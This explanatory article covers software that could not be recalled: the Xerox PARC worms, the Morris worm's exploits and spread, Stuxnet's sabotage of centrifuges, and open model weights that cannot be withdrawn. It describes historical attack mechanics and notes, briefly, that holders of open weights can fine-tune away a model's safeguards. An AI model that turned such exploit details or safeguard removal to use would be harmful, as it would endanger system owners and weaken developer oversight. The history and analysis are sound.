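# Software that could not be recalled after release, from the Morris worm to leaked model weights

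## What it means to recall software, and how worms and copied files differ

Some software stays in use long after its maker wants it gone because copies run or sit on machines the maker does not control. The best-known cases are the Morris worm, which spread through the early Internet in 1988 and had no stop mechanism; Stuxnet, a sabotage program that security researchers found in 2010; WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017 with the help of a leaked attack tool called EternalBlue; and LLaMA, an AI model from Meta whose files spread worldwide in 2023 by torrent (a download that its users pass on to one another). Nobody got all the copies back in any of these cases. The harm varied enormously, and where it stopped, the reasons differed.

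Recalling a program or file, in the strict sense, means withdrawing it after release so that no usable copy remains outside its maker's control. This is harder than recalling physical goods. A carmaker that gets a faulty car back knows the owner no longer has it, but someone who deletes a file may have another copy on a backup drive, and the maker usually has no way to check.

A legal recall can require less than retrieving or disabling every copy. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A withdrawal, defined in the same article, is a measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions depend on what the measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. A company that told every customer to switch a system off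 would have carried out a recall even if a hundred customers ignored the message. That may be good enough for a defective hiring tool, but not for a program that copies itself or a file that people want to keep, because more copies can be made from those that remain.

### Ending the harm without a recall

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine and runs without attaching itself to another program. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, distinguished worms from viruses, which insert themselves into other programs and run only when somebody runs those programs. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, called the 1988 program a virus, based on a careful comparison with biology, but "worm" became the usual name.

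Most hostile worms get into a machine with an exploit, which is code or data that uses a flaw in other software to make the machine do something its owner did not allow. Once inside, the worm may run a payload, the part of a malicious program that does its intended work, such as deleting or stealing files, rather than spreading the program. Some worms contact a command server, from which infected computers fetch instructions or updates.

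Defenders can attack this arrangement at several points, and none of them requires a recall.

Stopping a program's running copies from a distance requires a stop mechanism, which is anything built into the program, such as a date, a marker or a signal, that makes its copies stop spreading or running. A command server can also work if the copies still contact it and whoever controls it is willing to send the order. Stopping a program does not restore the files it has already destroyed.

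They can repair the affected machines by removing the program, restoring the data and restarting whatever crashed. This is slow, often done one machine at a time, and the worm can reinfect a machine an hour later if the flaw it exploited is still there.

They can also close the flaw with a patch, which changes the software that the exploit relies on. NIST's *patch management* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards agency, says patches are often the only fully effective answer to a software flaw. But a patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it, and that can take weeks. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Most of their owners took sixteen days to close the flaw, and thousands had still not done so after six weeks.

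### The Xerox PARC worms

The first programs called "worms" were designed to be harmless, and their makers could stop them. They ran at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, on a local network of more than a hundred Altos, desktop computers that mostly sat idle at night. Shoch and Hupp, who described the programs in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), wanted to make the idle machines work together. They took the name from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can destroy a "tapeworm" program without also destroying the network it runs on.

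A PARC worm consisted of segments, each running on a different Alto. To add a machine, a segment queried the network's addresses in ascending order until it found an idle Alto. It then sent that Alto a request to restart over the network and load its new program from the segment. The Alto had to accept the request, and nothing on the network could force a restart, so the worm did not break into machines. The segments exchanged regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and recruited a replacement. A user could reclaim an Alto at any time by rebooting it, and the worm would then find another.

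One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of Alto computers had crashed. When they restarted one, it briefly ran its usual memory check, then the worm loaded a program into it and it crashed again. They guessed that a copy of the worm had become corrupted on its way between machines, so each new segment failed on starting up and the worm, still short of segments, kept searching for more machines. They could not tell which Altos held the live segments, and the building was large, with some rooms locked.

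They could stop the worm because they had built an emergency escape into its mechanism, out of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program sent a special packet into the network, and every running segment stopped on receiving it, whatever else it was doing. The packet could not restart the hundred or so Altos that had crashed, because a crashed Alto ran no program that could respond to the network. Somebody had to walk up to each one and restart it.

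It did come close to a true recall, though. Xerox ran the whole network, so a single packet could reach every segment. Shoch and Hupp had left out any code for writing to an Alto's disk, to reassure their colleagues, so a segment that stopped left no copy on the machine. They had also thought about how to stop the worm before they started it. They were lucky too, because the accident that apparently corrupted the start-up code could as easily have corrupted the few lines that listened for the packet.

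Shoch and Hupp then looked for the causes of unwanted growth in their worms. One was a break in the network. If the two segments of a worm lost contact, each registered the other as lost and started a replacement, so there were two worms when the link came back. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and had a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher" that monitored the network and could shrink or kill any worm that outgrew its limits. After these changes the worms stayed under control, and one ran for over a month until its makers stopped it. An older experiment on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, used a separate program to remove copies. A program called Creeper moved from computer to computer, and a later version left copies as it went. Its counterpart, Reaper, travelled the same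 network, searching for copies of Creeper and logging them out. Reaper did not rely on Creeper's code to do this, but it did need access to every machine where a copy might be.

### When a worm dies out

If a worm has no stop mechanism, whether its outbreak ends depends mostly on R, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects before somebody cleans it. If the outbreak starts with one machine, the machines it infects directly are round 1, the machines those infect are round 2, and so on. The expected number of new infections in round n is Rⁿ.

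At R = 2 the tenth round adds 1,024 machines, and the total stands at 2,047. At R = 0.8 the tenth round adds about a tenth of a machine, which is to say that most outbreaks are over by then. The expected total over all rounds, counting the first machine, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi worked out the theory for worms that pick their targets at random in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*. In their model, a worm is certain to die out if and only if R is 1 or less. Above 1, it may still die out by chance in its first few rounds. At R = 2, this happens to about one in five outbreaks that start from a single machine. At R = 0.8, outbreak sizes vary widely around the average of five. Their formula gives a variance of 125, so the standard deviation is about 11. In nearly half of these outbreaks the first machine infects nobody, while a few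 outbreaks reach dozens of machines before they end.

They also applied their model to Code Red, which probed Internet addresses at random. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, the worm needed about 11,930 probes on average to hit one. An infected machine that is disconnected before making that many probes therefore infects fewer than one other on average. If every machine had to stop at 10,000 probes and the outbreak began with ten infections, the model gives a 99% chance that fewer than 360 machines would be infected in total.

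R, the average number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect, is the product of three things defenders can influence: how many machines an infected one contacts per hour, what share of those have the flaw, and how many hours pass before somebody cleans the infected machine. If R is 2 and owners patch 60% of the vulnerable machines, 60% of the attempts that would have succeeded now fail, and R falls to 0.8. The outbreak then dies out even if the other 40% stay unpatched. Copies may survive on a disconnected laptop or in a researcher's archive without restarting it. Most worm outbreaks end in roughly this way, without a recall.

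Patching took days, while Code Red spread in hours, so Moore and colleagues put more hope in containment, which means blocking traffic between infected and clean machines. But in their simulations, blocking held back a realistic worm only if it started automatically within minutes and covered nearly every path across the Internet.

This arithmetic assumes that infected machines are independent of one another and alike on average, and that the share of machines that are vulnerable stays constant. The last assumption is reasonable early on but fails later. If infections doubled each round from one machine, by the eighteenth round the worm would need more machines than Code Red's entire vulnerable population. In practice, growth slows well before then because more and more probes reach machines the worm has already infected. For R = 0.8 this hardly matters, since the outbreak never uses up many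 machines. A more serious problem there is that R is an average. It can be 0.8 across the Internet and 2 inside a company that has patched nothing, and a surviving copy that reaches that company starts a new outbreak.

### When one copy is enough

A file that people choose to download spreads differently from a worm. The most important such file in the later cases is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send in requests, so it can cut off access at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights.

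Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of some weights, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each is 99% likely to comply, which is a generous assumption. The chance that no copy remains is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies would survive. For even odds of eliminating every copy, each holder would have to be 99.93% likely to delete theirs. With fewer holders, each still 99% likely to comply, the odds are better: the chance of complete deletion is about 37% with a hundred holders and 90% with ten. If acting on a leak is worthwhile at all, this is an argument for doing so in the first hours, when fewer people are likely to have copies.

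A single remaining copy is enough to make a recall fail, because files can be copied easily and exactly. Running the largest models takes a lot of computing power, but sharing their weights takes only storage and a network connection.

The calculation assumes that the holders decide independently, that all have the same probability of deleting the file, and that nobody makes new copies in the meantime. Assuming independence might make complete deletion look less likely than it is. If all 1,000 holders kept their only copy with one hosting company, and the company removed the file, all the copies would disappear at once. The other two assumptions make complete deletion look more likely than it is. If 990 holders will certainly delete the file and ten certainly won't, the average probability is still 99%, but complete deletion is impossible. Files that people want also tend to spread further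 once people learn that someone is trying to remove them.

A more fundamental difference is that people download a model on purpose, whereas the owner of an infected computer never asked for the worm and is usually glad to be rid of it. A patch stops a worm by fixing the flaw it exploits, but a model doesn't need a flaw to run, so there is no equivalent fix.

Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, counted the inability to rescind access among five distinctive properties of models with widely available weights, along with weaker monitoring of what people do with them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models,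 so they are not writing as opponents of open release. They add that a developer who finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Holders can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, which can add abilities or remove safeguards. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to install a version that restores them.

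## The Morris worm of 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, began writing a worm in October 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how weak security was on computer networks. He meant the worm to spread widely while using so little of each computer's time that nobody would notice it. On the evening of Wednesday 2 November he released it from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell, and within hours he could no longer control it.

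In 1988 the Internet linked about 60,000 computers on more than 500 networks, and its main users were American researchers. No single organisation ran it. GAO, the US government's audit office, told Congress in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that each site handled its own security, often through a researcher who managed the computers part-time.

### How the worm got in

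The worm could enter a machine in four ways. Two relied on flaws in service programs that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its version of Unix, the operating system on most Internet computers.

One of these programs, sendmail, delivered email. It had a debugging option that let a tester address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run those commands. Ordinary users didn't need the option, but many vendors shipped sendmail with it available. The worm connected to sendmail as if to deliver a message, turned on debugging and sent commands that installed a copy of itself.

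The other program, finger, gave out information about a machine's users, such as their full names and phone numbers. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked that the request fit. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 overwrote the stored address of the instructions the computer would run when the program finished. The new address pointed into the request itself, where the worm had put its own instructions. This attack worked only on VAX computers, because Morris had not written a version for others.

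People had noticed both weaknesses before. Eichin and Rochlis report that several sources had told Berkeley about the debugging option during an earlier release. Seeley adds in *A Tour of the Worm* that students at Santa Cruz had apparently broken in through a flaw similar to the one in finger. An administrator there wrote to Berkeley about the finger flaw earlier in 1988, but nobody at Berkeley saw how serious it was.

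The third way in was to guess passwords. Unix stored them in scrambled form, in a file that any user could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses the same way and compared the results, which left no trail of failed logins. It tried the account name, the name backwards, the name twice over and the user's own names, then a list of 432 words that it carried, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Spafford heard from some sites that this broke more than half their passwords. Since people often used the same password on several machines, one correct guess could open accounts elsewhere.

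The fourth was trust between machines. An administrator or user could list other computers whose users could log in without a password. The worm read these lists and tried the machines named on them, because the trust was often mutual.

However it got in, the worm first sent a 99-line program as source code. The victim's compiler turned this into a working program, which connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm in two precompiled versions, one for VAX computers and one for Sun 3 workstations. The worm therefore needed a working compiler on every machine it attacked, and defenders soon made use of that.

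### One copy in seven

Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris had each new copy look for another one already running there. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would mark itself to quit.

Morris also expected administrators to write a decoy that would answer as if it were a copy of the worm and make every newcomer quit. To get round this he had one new copy in seven, chosen at random, skip the check. Such a copy never tossed a coin and never quit. (The appeals court described the worm as asking each computer whether it already had a copy, and duplicating itself at every seventh "yes". According to the programmers who took the code apart, the new copy was already running on the machine, and had already tried to infect another one, by the time it checked.)

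Suppose that other infected machines reinfect one computer 70 times. About ten of the 70 new copies skip the check and stay for good. The other 60 toss coins with the original copy and with each other until, if everything works, only one of them is left. The computer then runs about eleven copies instead of the one Morris wanted, and the next 70 reinfections add about ten more. The number that skip the check varies randomly, but about three times in four it will be between seven and thirteen.

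Seventy reinfections was a plausible number for one machine. Spafford records that a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts through finger, all from Cornell, between midnight and 7:30 on the first morning. Not all of them necessarily succeeded, but Morris had plainly expected far fewer. He had also counted on restarts. A copy ran only in memory, so it disappeared when the computer shut down, which the court said happened once every week or two. If a machine had been reinfected only a handful of times between restarts, the one-in-seven rate would have done little harm.

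Seeley's department at the University of Utah recorded the worm's effect on its main computer. The load, or number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. Seventy-two minutes after the worm arrived, the load was 16. Five minutes later the computer reached its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms, but within about twenty minutes new ones had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the computer down. Later that night the load reached 37 even though he was killing worms continuously.

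Spafford thought the copies that skipped the check were probably the main cause of such overloads, but they can't have been the only cause. Filling Utah's 100 places with such copies would have taken about 700 successful reinfections in 77 minutes, or nine a minute. Some of the 100 were presumably ordinary programs, but even half that rate is hard to believe.

Seeley found other faults in the code that help explain it, as did Eichin and Rochlis. A copy that lost the coin toss went on attacking other machines and guessing passwords for some time before it quit. New copies didn't inherit the list of machines their parent had infected, so they promptly attacked the parent's machine again. The check also had time limits, which an overloaded machine often missed. A copy that got no answer in time kept running as if it were alone, so the check worked less well as a machine slowed down.

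These mistakes caused a lot of the damage, but they also made the worm easier to detect. Eichin and Rochlis thought reinfection was critical to its eventual failure, because the load made administrators notice the worm and act against it. If its check for existing infections had worked, the worm might have spread unnoticed for much longer.

### Why Morris could not stop it

Morris soon saw that the worm was reinfecting machines far faster than he had expected, but he could not send it a signal to stop. The Xerox PARC worms had stopped when they received a special packet, but Spafford found no mechanism in Morris's worm to halt its spread.

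The nearest thing to a stop mechanism was the mark that a copy set on itself after losing a coin toss to another copy. Nobody could trigger it remotely, because a copy ignored any coin toss that did not come from its own machine. Someone suggested early on that administrators could set the mark themselves by changing the system's software libraries. Eichin and Rochlis found that this did almost nothing, because a marked copy still worked through a batch of password guesses before it quit and could infect other machines in the meantime.

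The worm also had no command server. About one copy in fifteen tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but failed because of a programming error. Administrators at Berkeley never found a program waiting to receive the byte, and Seeley suspected a trick to implicate somebody else. Even if the byte had arrived, Morris would have learned at most where a copy was running.

The difficulty of stopping the worm was partly deliberate. Morris made it hard to detect and read so that other programmers could not easily kill it, and he added the one-in-seven rule to defeat a decoy that would otherwise have stopped the worm on any machine running the decoy. He also didn't give himself a way to control the worm after releasing it.

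That left him with the option of telling people how to protect their machines.

### A warning that took two days

Morris called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday 3 November, about ten hours after the worm's release, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for people who worked on the Internet's protocols. He wrote that a virus might be loose and gave three steps to stop it: turn off or repair finger, make sure sendmail had no debugging option, and turn off the service that let the worm use the passwords it had guessed.

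This was good advice, and Eichin and Rochlis believed that at that hour only the worm's author could have known how the finger attack worked. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked it out at about 8 a.m., but the colleague he wrote to did not read the message until the evening. The first public explanation to get through came from the University of Rochester at about 7:20 p.m. If Sudduth's warning had arrived promptly, administrators would have known about the finger attack nearly sixteen hours earlier.

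Each computer that handles a message adds a line to it with the time of arrival. Eichin and Rochlis printed these lines from the copy that reached MIT. With every time converted to Eastern, they run as follows:

| Where the message arrived | Time | Since posting |
|---|---|---|
| First computer at Brown University | Thursday 3:34 a.m. | – |
| Second computer at Brown | Thursday 3:47 a.m. | 13 minutes |
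| Relay that forwarded mail between networks | Thursday 3:47 a.m. | 13 minutes |
| SRI in California, which ran the mailing list | Saturday 2:23 a.m. | 46 hours 49 minutes |
| MIT | Saturday 5:59 a.m. | 50 hours 24 minutes |

The message took a little over 50 hours to reach MIT. In their text, however, Eichin and Rochlis give a delay of 20 hours before it reached SRI and another 6 before it reached MIT, or 26 in total. They seem to have subtracted the clock times without looking at the dates. From 3:47 in the morning to 23:23, the Pacific time that SRI's computer recorded, is about 20 hours, and from 23:23 to 5:59 is about six and a half, but the 23:23 was on Friday, not Thursday. Seeley's "almost two days" fits the printed times.

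The court blamed a clogged network for the delay. But according to Seeley, the relay's operators had shut it down to fight the worm, and the message spent more than 46 of its 50 hours in transit there. By the time the message reached MIT, administrators had removed the worm from most sites. Eichin and Rochlis first read the message on Saturday afternoon.

Even if the message had arrived promptly, it would not have been a recall, because thousands of administrators would still have had to trust an anonymous sender and change their own machines in the middle of the night.

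### The fixes that went astray

The people trying to help had the same trouble with the mail as Morris did. Peter Yee, a NASA researcher at Berkeley that night, posted the first public alarm at 2:28 a.m. The Berkeley group then prepared a patch for sendmail and sent it out just before 6 a.m. In *Virus (READ THIS IMMEDIATELY)*, Bostic (1988) asked two colleagues elsewhere to post it as soon as possible to whatever newsgroups they thought appropriate.

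One of the two was Spafford, at Purdue. At 7:30 his machines were too overloaded for him to read his mail. He assumed the cause was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He read the message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than thirty other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing about the worm until then. His email did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

The patch stopped the worm from entering through sendmail, but it also let anyone switch debugging on by sending sendmail an empty command, so Bostic sent out a correction at 11:12 a.m. The worm also had other ways in. That afternoon, people at Purdue found that patched machines had caught the worm again, and Spafford posted a warning that the patch was not enough. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over twelve hours without telling everyone else.

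Warnings about the worm's attack on the finger program were also delayed. Two programmers at Purdue worked out the attack at about 6 p.m., but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university. Somebody at MIT reproduced the attack and telephoned Berkeley, but neither MIT nor Berkeley posted anything about it at the time. Berkeley sent out patches for sendmail and finger that night, but they arrived corrupted, and many sites did not get them until the next day.

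Many administrators had meanwhile made things worse by turning off their mail to keep out the worm, which came in through the mail program. At 3:10 a.m. MIT's Media Lab announced that it would refuse outside mail until somebody had worked out how to get rid of the worm and could spread the instructions without email. Eichin and Rochlis called shutting off mail a serious mistake. The worm could still get in through finger or a guessed password, and the shutdowns kept emailed instructions for stopping it from reaching those sites and others further along the mail route.

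Disconnecting from the network entirely kept the worm out, and it may have been the best choice that night for a site with no Unix expert. But it also cut people off from the fixes they needed to reconnect safely. GAO found that some sites still had computers off the network almost a month later. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and they did much of the work of analyzing the worm.

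### What kept the damage down

The worm ran only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using Berkeley Unix or a close relative. These machines were popular, but most computers on the Internet were never in danger, and Eichin and Rochlis concluded that a network is safer with a variety of systems on it. The worm made 210 attempts to infect computers at the University of Pennsylvania in twelve hours, and all of them failed. Its small loading program did run on some computers of other makes and slowed them down, but the worm itself could not start there.

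Morris could have extended the worm's reach without much more work, because some of its limits came only from what he had not got round to writing. Sun's version of finger had the same flaw as the VAX version, and Spafford noted that somebody could have written the missing attack for Sun machines in a matter of hours. The loading program could also fetch up to 20 files but fetched only three.

The worm also had no destructive payload. It deleted only files it had created, changed no one else's files, left no code behind to run later, and sent no passwords back to its author. The losses were computer time and people's own time.

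Defenders also found simple ways to block the worm. Renaming the compiler and linker, which it needed to build itself on a new machine, was enough to stop an infection, and Berkeley recommended this in its first fix. People at Purdue found that an administrator could more easily block the worm by creating a directory with the same name and location as the program it would build. The worm could neither delete the directory nor replace it. This took one short command and no knowledge of how the worm had got in. Infection attempts still continued and used up computer time.

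Running copies of the worm existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed them. On Wednesday night this didn't help, because new copies arrived within minutes. Once an administrator had closed the routes the worm used to get in, or had stopped it from building itself on the machine, a restart was enough.

The people who worked all this out mostly knew each other already. They telephoned, and they wrote to a mailing list that Spafford set up on Thursday night and that grew to over 300 members. According to Eichin and Rochlis, every site that responded quickly and made real progress in understanding the worm had the source code for Unix, so its programmers could read the flawed programs and repair them without waiting for a vendor. The MIT group finished translating the worm back into readable code at about 5 a.m. on Friday, and Berkeley finished a few hours later. There was some luck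 in this as well: Berkeley's annual Unix workshop opened that Thursday, and about forty important system administrators and developers were in town for it. (Their own sites had to manage without them.)

Sites outside this circle did worse. Researchers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that they received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert on site to judge which to trust. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and finger. One vendor said that a single fix required about twelve patches for its various machines and Unix versions, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

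By Friday evening, two days after the release, the worm was gone from most sites, but monitoring equipment kept recording infection attempts, apparently from copies still running. A staff member at the National Computer Security Center told Spafford that the last attempt came in early December. By then, the remaining copies could find few machines to infect.

Researchers also had copies of the worm in their files, and one attempt was made to get a copy back. A week after the outbreak, somebody at Purdue made a partly decoded version available to other researchers. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, telephoned several people there to have it removed. The matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought this was pointless, because any infected site could easily produce the same version. They worried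 more about the fully decoded version, which a person with little skill could have altered to do damage and released again. The MIT group decided to keep its own copy private, at least until sites had time to close the flaws.

### How many machines

Most accounts of the worm put the number of infected machines at 6,000, or 10% of the Internet. GAO also reported "up to 6,000" out of more than 60,000, but noted that nobody had made an official estimate.

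Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT, trace the figure of 6,000 infected machines to a television interview. On Thursday night, two of their colleagues told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and guessed that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call this "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied the 10% to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

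Sites differed in how many vulnerable machines they had, so even if the guess was right for MIT, there is no reason to expect the same share elsewhere. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the Internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines. Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines also comes to under 3,000.

The lower range seems more likely because it came from asking the people affected, but it is also uncertain. Eichin and Rochlis quote a message from Stanford reporting that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines and giving a figure of about 2,500. If that was a count of infected machines, Stanford's total alone would nearly equal the Harvard researcher's upper limit. It may just as well have been a hurried guess at how many machines Stanford had.

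Estimates of the cost are less reliable. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. According to GAO, NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore reported $100,000, mostly in staff time. If those figures are right, the bottom of the range is too low, because these two government laboratories alone lost $172,500.

GAO also reported a warning by computer experts that, with a few changes, the worm could have caused widespread damage by erasing files, or by staying hidden for weeks while it altered information. This is believable, because the worm already had the access to do some of this. It almost never gained an administrator's full powers, so on most machines it could have destroyed only what the account it was using could change. But at a site where it had guessed half the passwords, it could have erased the files belonging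 to half the users, and the patches and restarts that ended the outbreak would not have restored them.

### CERT and the trial

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center brought together about fifty people who had fought the worm. They credited its quick end almost entirely to personal contacts, and recommended a permanent crisis centre. DARPA, the defence research agency that had started the Internet's first network, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to the middle of November, which conflicts with Spafford's account. Spafford, who had spoken to a member of CERT's staff, wrote that DARPA was prompted by a separate break-in on 29 November, coming so soon after the worm.

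CERT began with five people in a coordination centre and over a hundred specialists it could call on. Its job was to coordinate the response to emergencies, pass on information about flaws and fixes, and promote better security. It could recommend a patch but had no authority to make anybody install it. Two other agencies worked on separate communication systems in case the Internet's mail failed again, the problem that had delayed Sudduth's warning.

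It was unclear at first whether Morris had committed a federal crime. GAO noted in June 1989 that no federal court had yet tried a case of this kind, and that the most relevant law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, left important terms undefined. Prosecutors charged him under the act, and a jury convicted him. The act allowed up to five years in prison, but in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

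Morris appealed, partly on the question of intent. The act applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents others from using the computers, causing losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision, so the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access.

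The Second Circuit disagreed. The judges found the grammar inconclusive, so they compared the sentence with the version Congress passed in 1984. That version put "knowingly" before both the part about access and the part about damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before access. The judges admitted that some remarks in the committee reports favoured Morris, including a description of the offence as "malicious damage", but they gave more weight to the change in wording.

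Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and anyone on the network could use sendmail and finger. The judges answered that he had not used either program for anything like its intended purpose, and that the worm had guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals judges accepted that Morris had tried to keep the worm from interfering with anybody's work and had tried to warn people when it did. But they read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as requiring the government to prove only that he meant to break in, so neither effort was a defence.

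## Stuxnet and its spread outside its target

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Unlike the Morris worm of 1988, which its author had no way to stop, Stuxnet had an expiry date, an uninstall routine and servers from which its copies could fetch new code. It still infected about 100,000 computers, nearly all of them outside the plant.

The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, when the earliest known version was more than two and a half years old. In June 2012 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* each reported, citing officials, that American and Israeli experts had made it. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) noted the reports that week. At the time, the US government had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

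### What it did to the centrifuges

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas very fast, which separates the isotope needed for nuclear fission from the rest. At Natanz, Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, ran the centrifuges' motors and valves. Engineers write a controller's program in Siemens's Step 7 software on an ordinary Windows computer and load it over a cable. The controller can then run with the computer unplugged. Stuxnet infected the Windows computer to change the program on the controller.

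The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges by changing their speed. Researchers at the security company Symantec analyzed these versions and published the timetable of the attack in a dossier, last updated in February 2011. For about 13 days, the code on the controller only monitored the motors to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then set them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it set them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then to 1,064 hertz. After another 27 days, it started again with the high speed.

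Zetter (2025), a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, explained the purpose of the two speeds in *Fully Operational*, testimony to a House subcommittee. The high speed would wear the centrifuges out or send them out of control. The low speed let the separated isotopes mix again, so the plant produced less enriched uranium than its engineers expected.

The engineers could not see this on their screens because, during each attack, the worm replayed normal readings it had recorded earlier. It also suspended the controller's usual program, probably including the part that would have shut the machines down safely. An engineer who inspected the program saw a clean copy, and if anyone loaded a new one, the worm infected it on its way to the controller.

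Symantec researchers later found an older version, 0.5, which attacked the valves instead. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe how it looked for the labels that Natanz used for its cascades, or groups of 164 connected centrifuges, and picked six cascades. It waited, typically for about a month, until they were running steadily. Then it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade while gas kept flowing in. The attack lasted up to about two hours, or until the pressure reached five times normal, at which point the gas can turn solid and damage the equipment.

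### Reaching computers that were not online

Neither the controllers nor the computers that programmed them were connected to the Internet, so the attackers could not log in from outside. Somebody had to bring the code in, and it then had to find the right computer and carry out the attack without further instructions.

Zetter told Congress that the attackers needed an insider to deliver the code. *Stuxnet* (2014), a study by the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that the 2009 and 2010 versions took a less direct route, first infecting five Iranian companies that worked on industrial control systems or supplied parts for them. In a press summary, Kaspersky (2014) suggested that the attackers expected these companies to exchange data with clients such as the enrichment plant. Both accounts may be right, since an insider could have delivered version 0.5, which Kaspersky's study doesn't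 cover.

The attackers could not know which laptop, USB stick or project file would eventually reach Natanz. A worm that copied itself onto all of them was more likely to get there than a program that stayed on one machine, but it also spread everywhere else the sticks and files went.

The known versions differed mainly in how they spread:

| Version | Earliest date | Ways of spreading | Stop date |
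|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Step 7 project files, including those on USB sticks | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | Compiled 22 June 2009 | Project files; any USB stick, through Windows's autorun feature; shared network folders; two flaws in Windows network services; a password built into Siemens database software | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.100 | Compiled 1 March 2010 | As in 1.001, but with a flaw in Windows shortcut files in place of autorun | 24 June 2012 |
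| 1.101 | Compiled 14 April 2010 | Almost identical to 1.100 | 24 June 2012 |

Version 0.5 infected only Step 7 projects, the files where engineers keep a controller's program. It spread when somebody opened an infected project in Step 7, so it stayed among people who worked with Siemens controllers. The 2009 version could infect almost any office computer running Windows. In March 2010 the makers added code that exploited the shortcut flaw, which let Stuxnet infect a computer when somebody opened the folder on an infected USB stick.

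McDonald and colleagues don't know whether the valve attack worked, but they think the change of method suggests that it did not do everything the attackers wanted. Stuxnet's makers compiled the first of the more aggressive versions twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading.

### How many centrifuges it broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged 1,000 centrifuges. This figure comes from two accounts that disagree about the date, and *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints extracts from both.

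In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that an attack in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after security researchers had found the worm, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning.

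Either Natanz lost about 1,000 centrifuges twice within a year, or one of the dates is wrong. The earlier date has more support. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". That points to the middle of 2009, when the attackers released version 1.001. The newspaper's account has newer versions of the worm hitting Natanz after its discovery, but Symantec recovered no complete version compiled later than April 2010. (It did find a driver file that probably belonged to another one.)

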